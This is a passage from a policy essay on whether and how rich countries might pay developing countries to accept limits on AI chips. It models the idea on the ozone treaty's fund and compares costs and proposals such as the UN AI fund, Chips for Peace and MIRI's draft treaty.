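| Chip, $26,000 spread over four years | $6,500 |
| Share of server, network and building, $14,000 over four years | $3,500 |
| Electricity, 1.4 kilowatts at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour | $1,470 |
| Staff and repairs | $2,000 |
| Total cost of owning | $13,470 |
| Cost of renting, at $2.35 an hour | $20,590 |
| Extra cost of renting | $7,120 |

Renting an H100 costs more than owning one only if the chip is kept busy. An owner pays $13,470 a year whether or not anyone uses it. In October 2026 the cloud companies Lambda and Runpod listed H100s at $3.99 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs. At that price, renting is cheaper for anyone who needs the chip for less than about 3,400 hours a year, or 39% of the time. Many universities and ministries would need it for less time than that, so renting would leave them with no extra cost to compensate.

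Weaker chips can be a much more expensive way to get the same computing power. By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a dollar spent on GB300s bought 2.33 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on H100s, while a dollar spent on H20s bought 0.32 times as much. A buyer limited to H20s would therefore need about $7.3 million to match what $1 million buys in GB300s. This comparison exaggerates the loss for someone who only runs finished models, because that work also depends heavily on memory. Still, restricted access to the best chips is the most critical cost burden on Chinese AI data centres, according to an analysis cited in *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026).

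A fund could handle all this with rules like those of the Multilateral Fund, as long as its members agreed on a reference price. That would be difficult because published prices differ widely. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a November 2026 median of $1.60 an hour for a group of chips that includes the H100 and older, cheaper models. Amazon's prepaid price for an H100 in October was $5.97 an hour.

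### Growth forgone

There is no agreed way to measure how much a country's economy loses from having too few chips. The most prominent recent claim about the gains from AI is that it could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. This claim appears in the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), a press release for the Bank's annual development report.

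The claim makes more sense for particular services, such as getting a basic diagnosis to villages without a doctor, than for national income. It can hardly be an income forecast, because an economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about 7.2 times as large in a century, and would need to grow by about 22% a year to do the same in a decade. The claim also covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't show what an extra thousand chips would be worth. The Bank makes it conditional on governments closing gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions.

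The Bank's experts doubt that poor countries need computing power most. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said they "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends low-cost tools but warns that countries must also adapt the tools they import to local languages, data and institutions. Adapting a model takes some computing power, though usually far less than training a large one.

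A small difference in the assumed effect on growth could change the payment tenfold. Take a country with an economy of $50 billion that would grow by 5% a year without a cap. If the cap lowers its growth to 4.9%, it loses about $320 million of output over three years, compared with about $32 million if growth falls only to 4.99%. Economists could not reliably detect either effect because harvests, commodity prices and elections also affect growth, so the country would argue for the higher figure and donors for the lower one.

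A fund could also pay twice for the same loss if it covered both the extra cost of renting computing power abroad and lost growth. If a bank can rent everything it needs and the fund covers the extra cost, the bank's output does not fall, so the country loses no growth as a result. Lost growth should count only where no substitute is available, or where the country loses something that renting cannot replace, such as engineers' experience of running a large data centre. A fund would probably do better to pay for training those engineers than to try to estimate the lost growth.

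### What one country's cap would cost

At Epoch AI's 2025 price, 50,000 H100s cost $1.3 billion. GB300s with the same total performance cost about $560 million. Neither figure includes servers, buildings or electricity. The ozone fund has $695 million to share among all its recipients over three years, so the chips for a single country would cost between 80% of the fund and almost twice the fund.

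Supplying all 147 Article 5 parties with GB300s on this scale would cost about $82 billion, or 118 times the ozone fund's three-year budget. Renting is no cheaper, since 50,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour cost just over $1 billion a year.

These sums are what it would cost to give countries the computing power for free, which is more than they would lose under a cap. A country barred from buying $1.3 billion of chips keeps the money, so it loses only the difference between the chips' value to it and their price.

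Even the smaller amount could be too much for a fund the size of the ozone treaty's. If a cap forced Malaysian companies to rent 50,000 H100s abroad instead of owning them, the extra cost in the table would be $356 million a year, or almost $1.1 billion over three years. Donors would hesitate to pay this to a middle-income country with a thriving data-centre industry, just as some already hesitate to pay China under the ozone treaty.

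### A package for a low-income country

Helping a poor country with modest needs is far cheaper. Suppose such a country agrees to track its AI chips and allow inspections, and in return a fund pays for the tracking and inspections and rents 200 H100s abroad for the country's hospitals, universities and ministries. The rent is based on the March 2026 price, and the other costs are assumptions.

| Item | Cost over three years |
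|---|---|
| Ten licensing, customs and inspection officials, at $30,000 a year each | $900,000 |
| A chip register and staff training | $500,000 |
| Security for one small national data centre | $1,000,000 |
| Outside audits, at $100,000 a year | $300,000 |
| 200 H100s rented around the clock, at $2.35 an hour | $12,350,000 |
| Total | $15,050,000 |

Compensating 25 such countries would cost $376 million, a little over half the current budget of the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund. The compliance items come to $2.7 million per country, compared with the average of $1.9 million that the fund has approved for a country's HFC plan. Rented chips make up more than 80% of the bill, and renting them at $3.99 an hour would raise the total per country from about $15 million to about $23.7 million.

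The Fund's rules would not allow most of this. If the country would otherwise have bought 200 H100s and kept them busy, only the extra cost of renting, about $4.3 million, is incremental, which reduces the package to $7 million. If the country would never have bought them, the incremental cost of renting is zero. Donors might still think $15 million a good price for a country's cooperation, but they would then be paying the country to join rather than compensating it for a loss.

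### Countries that would not reach the cap

The second case is the likelier one. Most developing countries have very little advanced computing power, as the World Bank's figures for June 2025 show. They cover co-location data centres, which rent out space for other companies' machines, and measure capacity in megawatts:

| Income group | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|
| High | 77% |
| Upper-middle | 18% |
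| Lower-middle | 5% |
| Low | Less than 0.1% |

These figures leave out data centres that companies build for themselves, and much of the capacity they include is not used for AI. AI chips are even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in May 2025 and China had 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else, including Europe and Japan. Middle-income countries other than China and India have almost half of the world's people but, according to the World Bank, only 1% of the capacity of the top 500 supercomputers.

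Emerging markets have built more data centres than these shares suggest. *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, from IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector lender, counts almost 3,000. It also finds that costs rise faster with size in upper-middle-income countries than in rich ones, possibly because companies there have worse access to technology and smaller economies of scale.

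Many countries would run into other obstacles well before they reached a chip cap, and lifting the cap would not remove those obstacles. Running as many H100s as the cap allows would take about 70 megawatts around the clock, or 14% of the supply in a country whose grid delivers 500 megawatts. At a panel in February 2026, the head of Nasscom, India's software industry association, named as obstacles unreliable electricity, weak connections, scattered and poor data, a lack of skilled people and the price of computing power, which is high even after adjusting for local purchasing power. Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026) summarises the panel.

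A cap that a country would never have reached costs it nothing, so a fund that pays only for losses would owe it nothing.

Governments can reply that a cap does harm before anyone reaches it. A data centre's owner often pays for a grid connection and cables much larger than the first building needs, expecting to recover the money by expanding. If a rival could use up the rest of the country's allowance first, the owner may prefer to build elsewhere. Students have less reason to train for an industry that cannot legally grow. Even a cap that looks distant may be close, since a country with 1,000 H100-equivalents that grew at the world's rate would reach 50,000 in a little over three years.

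This is a strong argument for a country like Indonesia, where companies are already building data centers. It is much weaker for a country that cannot reliably power its hospitals, since its stock of chips is unlikely to triple every year. For countries between these two, nobody can tell whether an investor stayed away because of the cap or because of power cuts, and every government would have a reason to blame the cap.

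An agreement could avoid much of the argument by automatically raising a country's cap once the country had used, say, 70% of it. That would reassure investors and cost donors nothing. It would also add little risk if the danger lies in very large training runs and the agreement separately limited the size of any one cluster.

### Cash or computing power

A fund could give countries money or services, such as guaranteed hours on foreign chips or free use of advanced models. Nasscom's head also suggested shared clusters and cloud credits.

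Cash lets a government address its worst shortage. If the electricity fails every afternoon, a substation may do more for AI in that country than another thousand hours of chip time. But the government could also spend the cash on chips from outside the agreement, or on something unrelated to AI. The Multilateral Fund limits this risk by paying for listed equipment and services through international agencies, and a chip fund could do the same.

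Compensation given as computing time instead of money protects the recipient from rising prices. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes largely to a surge in demand for AI models. A grant of $1 million would have paid for about 588,000 hours before the increase and 426,000 after it. If the donor had instead promised 500,000 hours, the recipient would still have received all of them after the increase, and the donor would have paid the extra cost.

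But a promise of hours on a particular chip becomes less useful as better chips appear. Sarı's median price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while the price of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. A donor that had promised hours on old chips could have met its obligation for less and less money while recipients fell further behind. The promise would have to specify current chips, or an amount of TPP that rises every year.

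Donors would also want credit for more than their donated computing time costs them. On the assumptions used above, an hour on an H100 costs its owner about $1.54, while Lambda and Runpod list it at $3.99. A company with idle chips could give away a million hours that cost it $1.5 million and claim to have contributed $4 million. A similar problem arises in the Multilateral Fund, whose donors can already cover part of their share by running projects. A fund for computing power could solve it by crediting donated hours at an agreed cost.

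Payment in kind has a clear security advantage because the chips stay in the donor's country. Nobody in the recipient country can smuggle them out, and the operator can watch for very large training runs. A poor country that failed a security test for owning chips might still receive rented computing power, although the operator would have to make sure the country did not pass its access on to someone else.

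For the same reason, recipients would depend on the donor. A company or government that can see who is training a large model may also be able to see what a health ministry is doing, and it can cut off the ministry's access in a dispute. It would help if recipients had a choice of suppliers and a right to keep using the service while other governments heard a complaint. Free access to a finished model makes a country even more dependent, because the supplier can change or withdraw the model. It also gives local engineers less practice than running their own models would.

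There is little evidence on whether compensation works better in cash or in kind. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) looked at nine international funds for health, climate and other purposes and found no published research that systematically compares ways of financing AI in low-income countries. Until such research exists, it seems sensible to pay cash for officials, security and electricity, which a country has to have at home, and to supply most of the computing power in kind.

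## Proposals to pair limits on computing power with access or money

Most plans to give poorer countries computing power would provide it as aid. A recipient would have to spend the money properly, but it would not have to limit its chips or adopt safety rules. The only proposals that resemble the ozone bargain are the few that would give a country chips, AI services or money in exchange for accepting restrictions.

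### Aid from a UN fund

The best-known plan is a global fund for AI, recommended in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. According to GZERO Media, the fund would collect public and private donations to "put a floor under the AI divide", mainly in countries that cannot pay for AI themselves.

UN member states then asked Secretary-General António Guterres how voluntary contributions could finance such a fund. His report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), proposes starting with $1 billion to $3 billion.

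The plan sorts countries into five tiers by what they can already do with AI. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few experts and usually no national AI strategy, while those in tier 4 build advanced models. The fund would start with tier 0 and try to move a group of countries up to tier 1 within two to four years. A tier 1 country has some basic computing power in its universities or ministries and is trying out AI in fields like health and farming. The Diffusion Rule's tiers, by contrast, gave the freest access to countries that already had the most chips. If the fund divided its money equally among the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get between $11 million and $33 million.

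Governments and charities would provide most of the money. Guterres also suggested that technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, they would need $6 trillion in transactions to raise $3 billion. Creditors could also cancel a country's debt if it invested an equal amount in AI.

The fund could pay in stages as a country reached agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. This condition would protect donors against waste, but it would not restrict how many chips a country has or what it trains on them.

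Progress has been slow. In February 2026 Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, according to UN News (2026). Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that in July he promised recommendations soon, and that by then more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN training network. The fund was still a proposal when he co-hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants there proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

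In Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a common framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared tests, safeguards, independent oversight and support for countries that need help applying it. That support could later become payment for adopting safety rules. For now, it would be only loosely tied to adopting them, because the framework would not be binding. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

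Velasco and colleagues, at Oxford, focus on how to run such a fund. A recipient government would write an investment plan covering data, algorithms and computing power, and independent experts would review it. The fund would usually pay for the first 12 months, then check the results before releasing more. No contributor would hold more than 20% of the votes, and the fund would keep a reserve equal to a year of planned spending. The reserve would be useful if a major donor left, as may soon happen to the Multilateral Fund. This proposal is also a form of aid, because its conditions again concern how a country spends the money.

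Fabro Steibel, who runs a Brazilian technology institute, has suggested a "Gavi for AI", after the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. At a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), he described three separate groups to raise the money, decide what to buy and distribute the purchases. Buying together could bring down prices, but it would do little about export controls, because a government that refuses a country a licence would presumably also refuse an alliance buying for that country.

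### Money from permit auctions

The UN and Oxford plans both depend on donors. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a source of money that does not. A regulator would cap the total computing power available for high-risk training runs and make AI developers obtain permits, which they could trade. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits:

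Permits needed = computing power used × risk multiplier

Suppose one permit covers 10²⁴ operations and costs $500,000. At a multiplier of 1, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need 100 permits and cost $50 million. A developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would pay $40 million, and a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would pay $75 million. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

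If the regulator auctioned the permits, it could spend the revenue on auditing and testing AI in countries that cannot yet do this themselves. The limit on computing power would then raise the money itself, an advantage over a fund that has to ask finance ministries for more every three years.

But the revenue would go first to whichever government held the auction, and its legislature would have to agree to send the money abroad. The revenue would also be unpredictable. Christoph points out that the European Union issued too many carbon permits at first and that their price crashed. If the price of AI permits also crashed, poorer countries would lose their funding.

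Christoph does not require recipients to accept any limits, so they would receive the money as aid. He does suggest that groups of countries could recognise each other's audits. If a country received auction money only after adopting the permit system, the proposal would become an exchange.

### Access in exchange for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the proposal closest to the ozone bargain. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group open to most states willing to accept its rules. Each member would regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) within its own territory. Members would work together to keep dangerous systems away from non-members, partly through export controls.

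In return, the countries that gain most from AI would have to share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. O'Keefe lists subsidised use of advanced models, help with adapting them, reserved computing time, training and cash. He wants recipients to take the lead in choosing among these, and he explicitly describes the benefits as compensation for the burden of the rules. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and software.

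Like the ozone treaty, O'Keefe's proposal combines common rules, payment and exclusion from trade. He does not specify the amounts and concedes that states might not be generous. He also worries that a country might collect chips or a copy of an advanced model, then leave the agreement and keep them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter deal, the Secure Chips Agreement. A country could not import advanced chips until an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI, and it would still have to buy the chips. This resembles the 1987 ozone treaty, which most developing countries declined to join and which had a trade ban but no fund.

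The strictest proposals aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the institute MIRI, sets out a draft agreement between the United States and China that other countries could join later. Its main limits, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require members to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so the limit would affect ordinary universities.

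With limits this low, almost any country with a modest data centre could break the agreement, because 200 H100s running at 40% of their advertised speed would complete 10²⁴ operations in just under five months. Small countries would therefore matter much more than they did under the Diffusion Rule, but MIRI lists no payment for joining. A country would join to keep using chips under supervision, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* similarly reserves for its members the chips that could lead to superintelligence. In MIRI's version, a council that initially includes only the United States and China decides by unanimous vote, so later members might never get the voting power that developing countries have under the ozone treaty.

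| Proposal | Who pays | What a country receives | What it must do | If it does not | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN fund | Voluntary donors | Grants for skills, data and computing power | Reach milestones | Payments could stop | Aid |
| Oxford framework | Donors and lenders, later private investors | Finance in stages | Show results | Later stages may go unfunded | Aid |
| Permit auctions | AI developers | Money for audits and testing | Not specified | Not specified | Aid |
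| Chips for Peace | Countries that gain most from AI | AI services, computing time, training or cash | Regulate frontier AI and help keep it from non-members | Possible expulsion and loss of chips | Exchange |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Buyers pay for their own chips | Permission to import chips | Get its AI rules certified | No advanced chips | Exchange, without money |
| US–China draft | Nobody | Supervised use of chips | Limit training and research, accept inspection | Sanctions, loss of chips, force as a last resort | Exchange, without money |

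### The nuclear precedent

O'Keefe took his title from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and he draws loosely on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they were to share in the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology.

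Nuclear controls are in one way a better model for chips than the ozone treaty. Governments wanted to eliminate CFCs, but they want to keep nuclear power and AI chips and prevent only certain uses of them. That makes inspection harder, because an inspector has to find out what a country is doing with equipment it is allowed to own. O'Keefe notes that chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

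The nuclear treaty's financial commitments are much weaker. It does not oblige anyone to meet a country's agreed costs, and the IAEA's technical aid depends largely on voluntary contributions. O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in the Global South think such programmes have fallen short of their promises. But countries seeking nuclear power had much more choice of supplier than buyers of the best AI chips have had. According to AI Frontiers, American and Soviet interests competed to sell countries nuclear power technology.

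North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports O'Keefe's concern about countries leaving. The country joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Rented computing power reduces this risk because the supplier can switch it off.

### What developing countries could offer or withhold

A country that sells chips can stop its own sales, but it has no right to search an office in another country. Indonesian officials raided a subsidiary of Megaspeed, the company accused of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, which the United States could not lawfully have done alone. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand could offer the same kind of help. Software that checks the location of chips would not replace that help.

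Countries can also offer land and electricity. A government could refuse to permit an American data centre unless local companies get better licensing terms. The threat is weak if the company can build across the border instead, so neighbouring governments would have to make it jointly. Alisson O'Beirne, a Canadian official on the "Gavi for AI" panel, made a similar point about the bargaining power of countries that act collectively.

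Buyers can also set conditions. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that AI companies should have to give her government a "kill switch" to cut off their models in an emergency as a condition of sale. President Macron of France wants companies to agree to safety principles before they get access to markets. The European Union might be able to insist on this, but Barbados is a small market that an AI company could do without.

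The remaining threat is to turn to China. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that 29 countries signed up to China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which opened in July 2026. O'Keefe expects Chinese offers of technology to come with fewer conditions than his own proposal. But a country that joins would still find it hard to get 50,000 Chinese chips, since China had few to spare in early 2025 and the United States has warned against using Huawei's.

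Most poor countries have little to bargain with in any of these ways. Few chips pass through them, and they are already short of electricity. They could still refuse to recognise the agreement as legitimate, which would matter to the UN but probably much less to an export control office.

### The inequality with chip values

The inequality used for the ozone treaty, G + P + T > C, shows the extent of this bargaining power. For chips, the extra cost of renting abroad gives rough values for T (the loss a state avoids by joining) and C (its cost of complying). This extra cost is about $21,400 for one H100 over three years.

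Suppose companies in a country with a large data-centre industry want to own 150,000 H100s. The agreement caps the country at 50,000, so they have to rent the other 100,000 abroad. If the country stays out, they cannot buy any and have to rent all 150,000. The cap does not affect a low-income country in the same agreement, which only has to spend $2.7 million on officials, security and records. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars over three years. It sets G, what a country gains from its own compliance, at zero because one country's compliance does little for its own safety.

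| Country | T | C | Payment needed to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre country, no other supplier | 3,204 | 2,136 | None |
| The same country, if Chinese chips halve its loss from staying out | 1,602 | 2,136 | Just over 534 |
| Low-income country that wants 200 H100s | 4.3 | 2.7 | None |
| Low-income country that wants none | 0 | 2.7 | Just over 2.7 |

The data-centre country in the first row joins without being paid because joining costs it $2.1 billion and staying out would cost it $3.2 billion. This may help explain why none of the five governments singled out in November 2026 refused to cooperate. The inequality shows whether a state will accept a bargain, but not whether the bargain is fair.

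Once the country can also get Chinese chips, the seller has to offer it $534 million or relax the cap. If the cap rose from 50,000 to 80,000 H100s, for example, compliance would cost the country about $1.5 billion and it would join without any payment. An American government would probably find it easier to approve 30,000 more chips than to ask Congress for the money.

### Why would anyone pay?

The main objection to an ozone bargain for chips can be set out as an argument with four premises:

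1. Rich countries paid developing countries to give up CFCs because CFCs released anywhere would have harmed the payers too.
2. Chips in a developing country do no such harm, and limits on them mainly protect the lead of the countries that have the most.
3. Those countries can protect their lead by refusing to sell, which needs nobody's consent.
4. Governments do not pay for what they can get free.

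If all four are true, the leading countries have no reason to pay.

The first premise is sound, since donors probably gained far more from the ozone treaty than they paid. The second is partly right. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would limit the most advanced AI to a small group of American allies, and countries outside that group gain nothing from being excluded. But BIS also wanted to stop weapons development and cyberattacks, which could harm people in any country, including those that sell the chips.

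Much of the danger also runs the other way, from countries that build advanced AI to those that don't. Gill pointed out that models may come from a couple of places but their risks can spread anywhere. He said high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Mottley agreed, when asked, that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. That payment would compensate for damage, though, and would not depend on Barbados accepting any limits.

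The third premise is the weakest. Refusing to sell chips stops direct sales, but not resale by a middleman in another country. Preventing resale takes local police, customs officers and courts, so a foreign government can ask for something in return for its help. CSET has already recommended public research funding, partly to compensate companies hurt by export controls and to persuade allies to cooperate, though it did not have developing countries in mind.

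The price of preventing chip diversion could be reasonable. Megaspeed allegedly diverted the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If a payment of $534 million prevented that much diversion, it would come to $1,780 per H100, or about 7% of the chip's price. Shared safety rules could also be worth paying for. If a company can avoid a ban on dangerous training by moving to a country without one, every country with a ban has an interest in helping that country adopt and enforce its own.

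This reply fails for a country with very few chips and no prospect of hosting a large training run, because such a country has almost no diversion to prevent and little for safety rules to regulate. The reply also fails where a threat works as well as a payment. Malaysia is already helping to enforce American rules without payment from the United States. Premise 4 then applies even though premise 3 is false.

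The reply also doesn't justify paying for a cap meant to keep a country behind. Safety rules can benefit both sides, but this kind of cap benefits the payer because it holds the other country back. That country's government could still agree to give up its chance of catching up in exchange for money. But the price would have to cover many years of lost growth, which nobody can measure, and it might well exceed what the lead is worth to the payer.

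A fund that paid the most to countries with the most smuggling would give governments a reason to tolerate it until they had signed an agreement. Paying for completed inspections and working customs offices would be safer.

### Can either side rely on the promise?

The Commerce Department set aside the Diffusion Rule's caps with a press release, and in November 2026 it imposed new terms on Malaysia and Brazil without first asking for comments. A country that built an inspection service in return for chips could lose access to them just as quickly. A treaty would offer somewhat more protection, since it could require notice before a country withdraws, as MIRI's draft does with a one-year period. But the United States, which has the most chips to offer, is unlikely to sign one soon. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist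 scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Promises of money are not much safer. The ozone fund has about as strong a case for donations as any fund could have, because it addresses a danger that everyone shares and has a 35-year record and nearly full compliance. Donors still agreed to little more than half of the lowest expert estimate for 2027–29, and Congress has halted American contributions. A chip fund would have a weaker case for money from the same finance ministries.

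Recipients could also break their promises by taking the money and ignoring smugglers. Paying in instalments after each inspection would limit donors' losses. The ozone treaty offers a useful precedent for protecting recipients, because it pauses penalties when promised help has not arrived. A chip agreement could go further and suspend a country's duties if its money or licences stopped. This would not bring the chips back, but the country would no longer have to meet duties it had accepted in return for that help.

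### The smallest workable package

An agreement has the best chance if it leaves out country caps, which are the hardest part to price and to justify. It could limit the size of individual training runs instead and pay for the work of checking. Each participating developing country would:

- keep a register of its data-centre chips, including Chinese ones
- allow location checks and inspections, and investigate suspected diversion
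- require permission for any training run above an agreed size

In return, a fund would pay the agreed cost of this work, and the United States would promise three years of licences to buyers that passed the checks. BIS could still refuse a buyer it had evidence against, but it would have to give a year's notice before changing the terms for a whole country. A country that failed to do the work would lose its next instalment and then its licensing terms. Where exporting chips is too great a security risk, the fund could offer rented computing power instead.

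The checks would cost about $2.7 million per country over three years, or about $68 million for 25 low-income countries. Adding 200 rented H100s per country would bring the total to $376 million, well under half of the smallest sum proposed for the UN's AI fund. Countries with large data-centre industries would need more inspectors, but their main reward would be predictable licences.

BIS would have to adopt the licensing promise, which it could do by regulation, without a treaty or money from Congress. A later administration could repeal that regulation. For the agreement to prevent much diversion, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand would have to take part, and their governments would need legal powers to inspect data centres and act on what they found.

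The money could come from other rich countries. Norway and Finland are plausible first donors, since 32 states and the European Commission have signed their call for control of frontier AI models. France is also plausible, because Macron wants every region to have its own computing power. The donors, the recipients and BIS would need a joint board. A double-majority rule like the ozone treaty's would stop either donors or recipients from changing the terms alone. If BIS stayed out, the others could still pay for safety rules and rented computing power, but they could not promise American chips.
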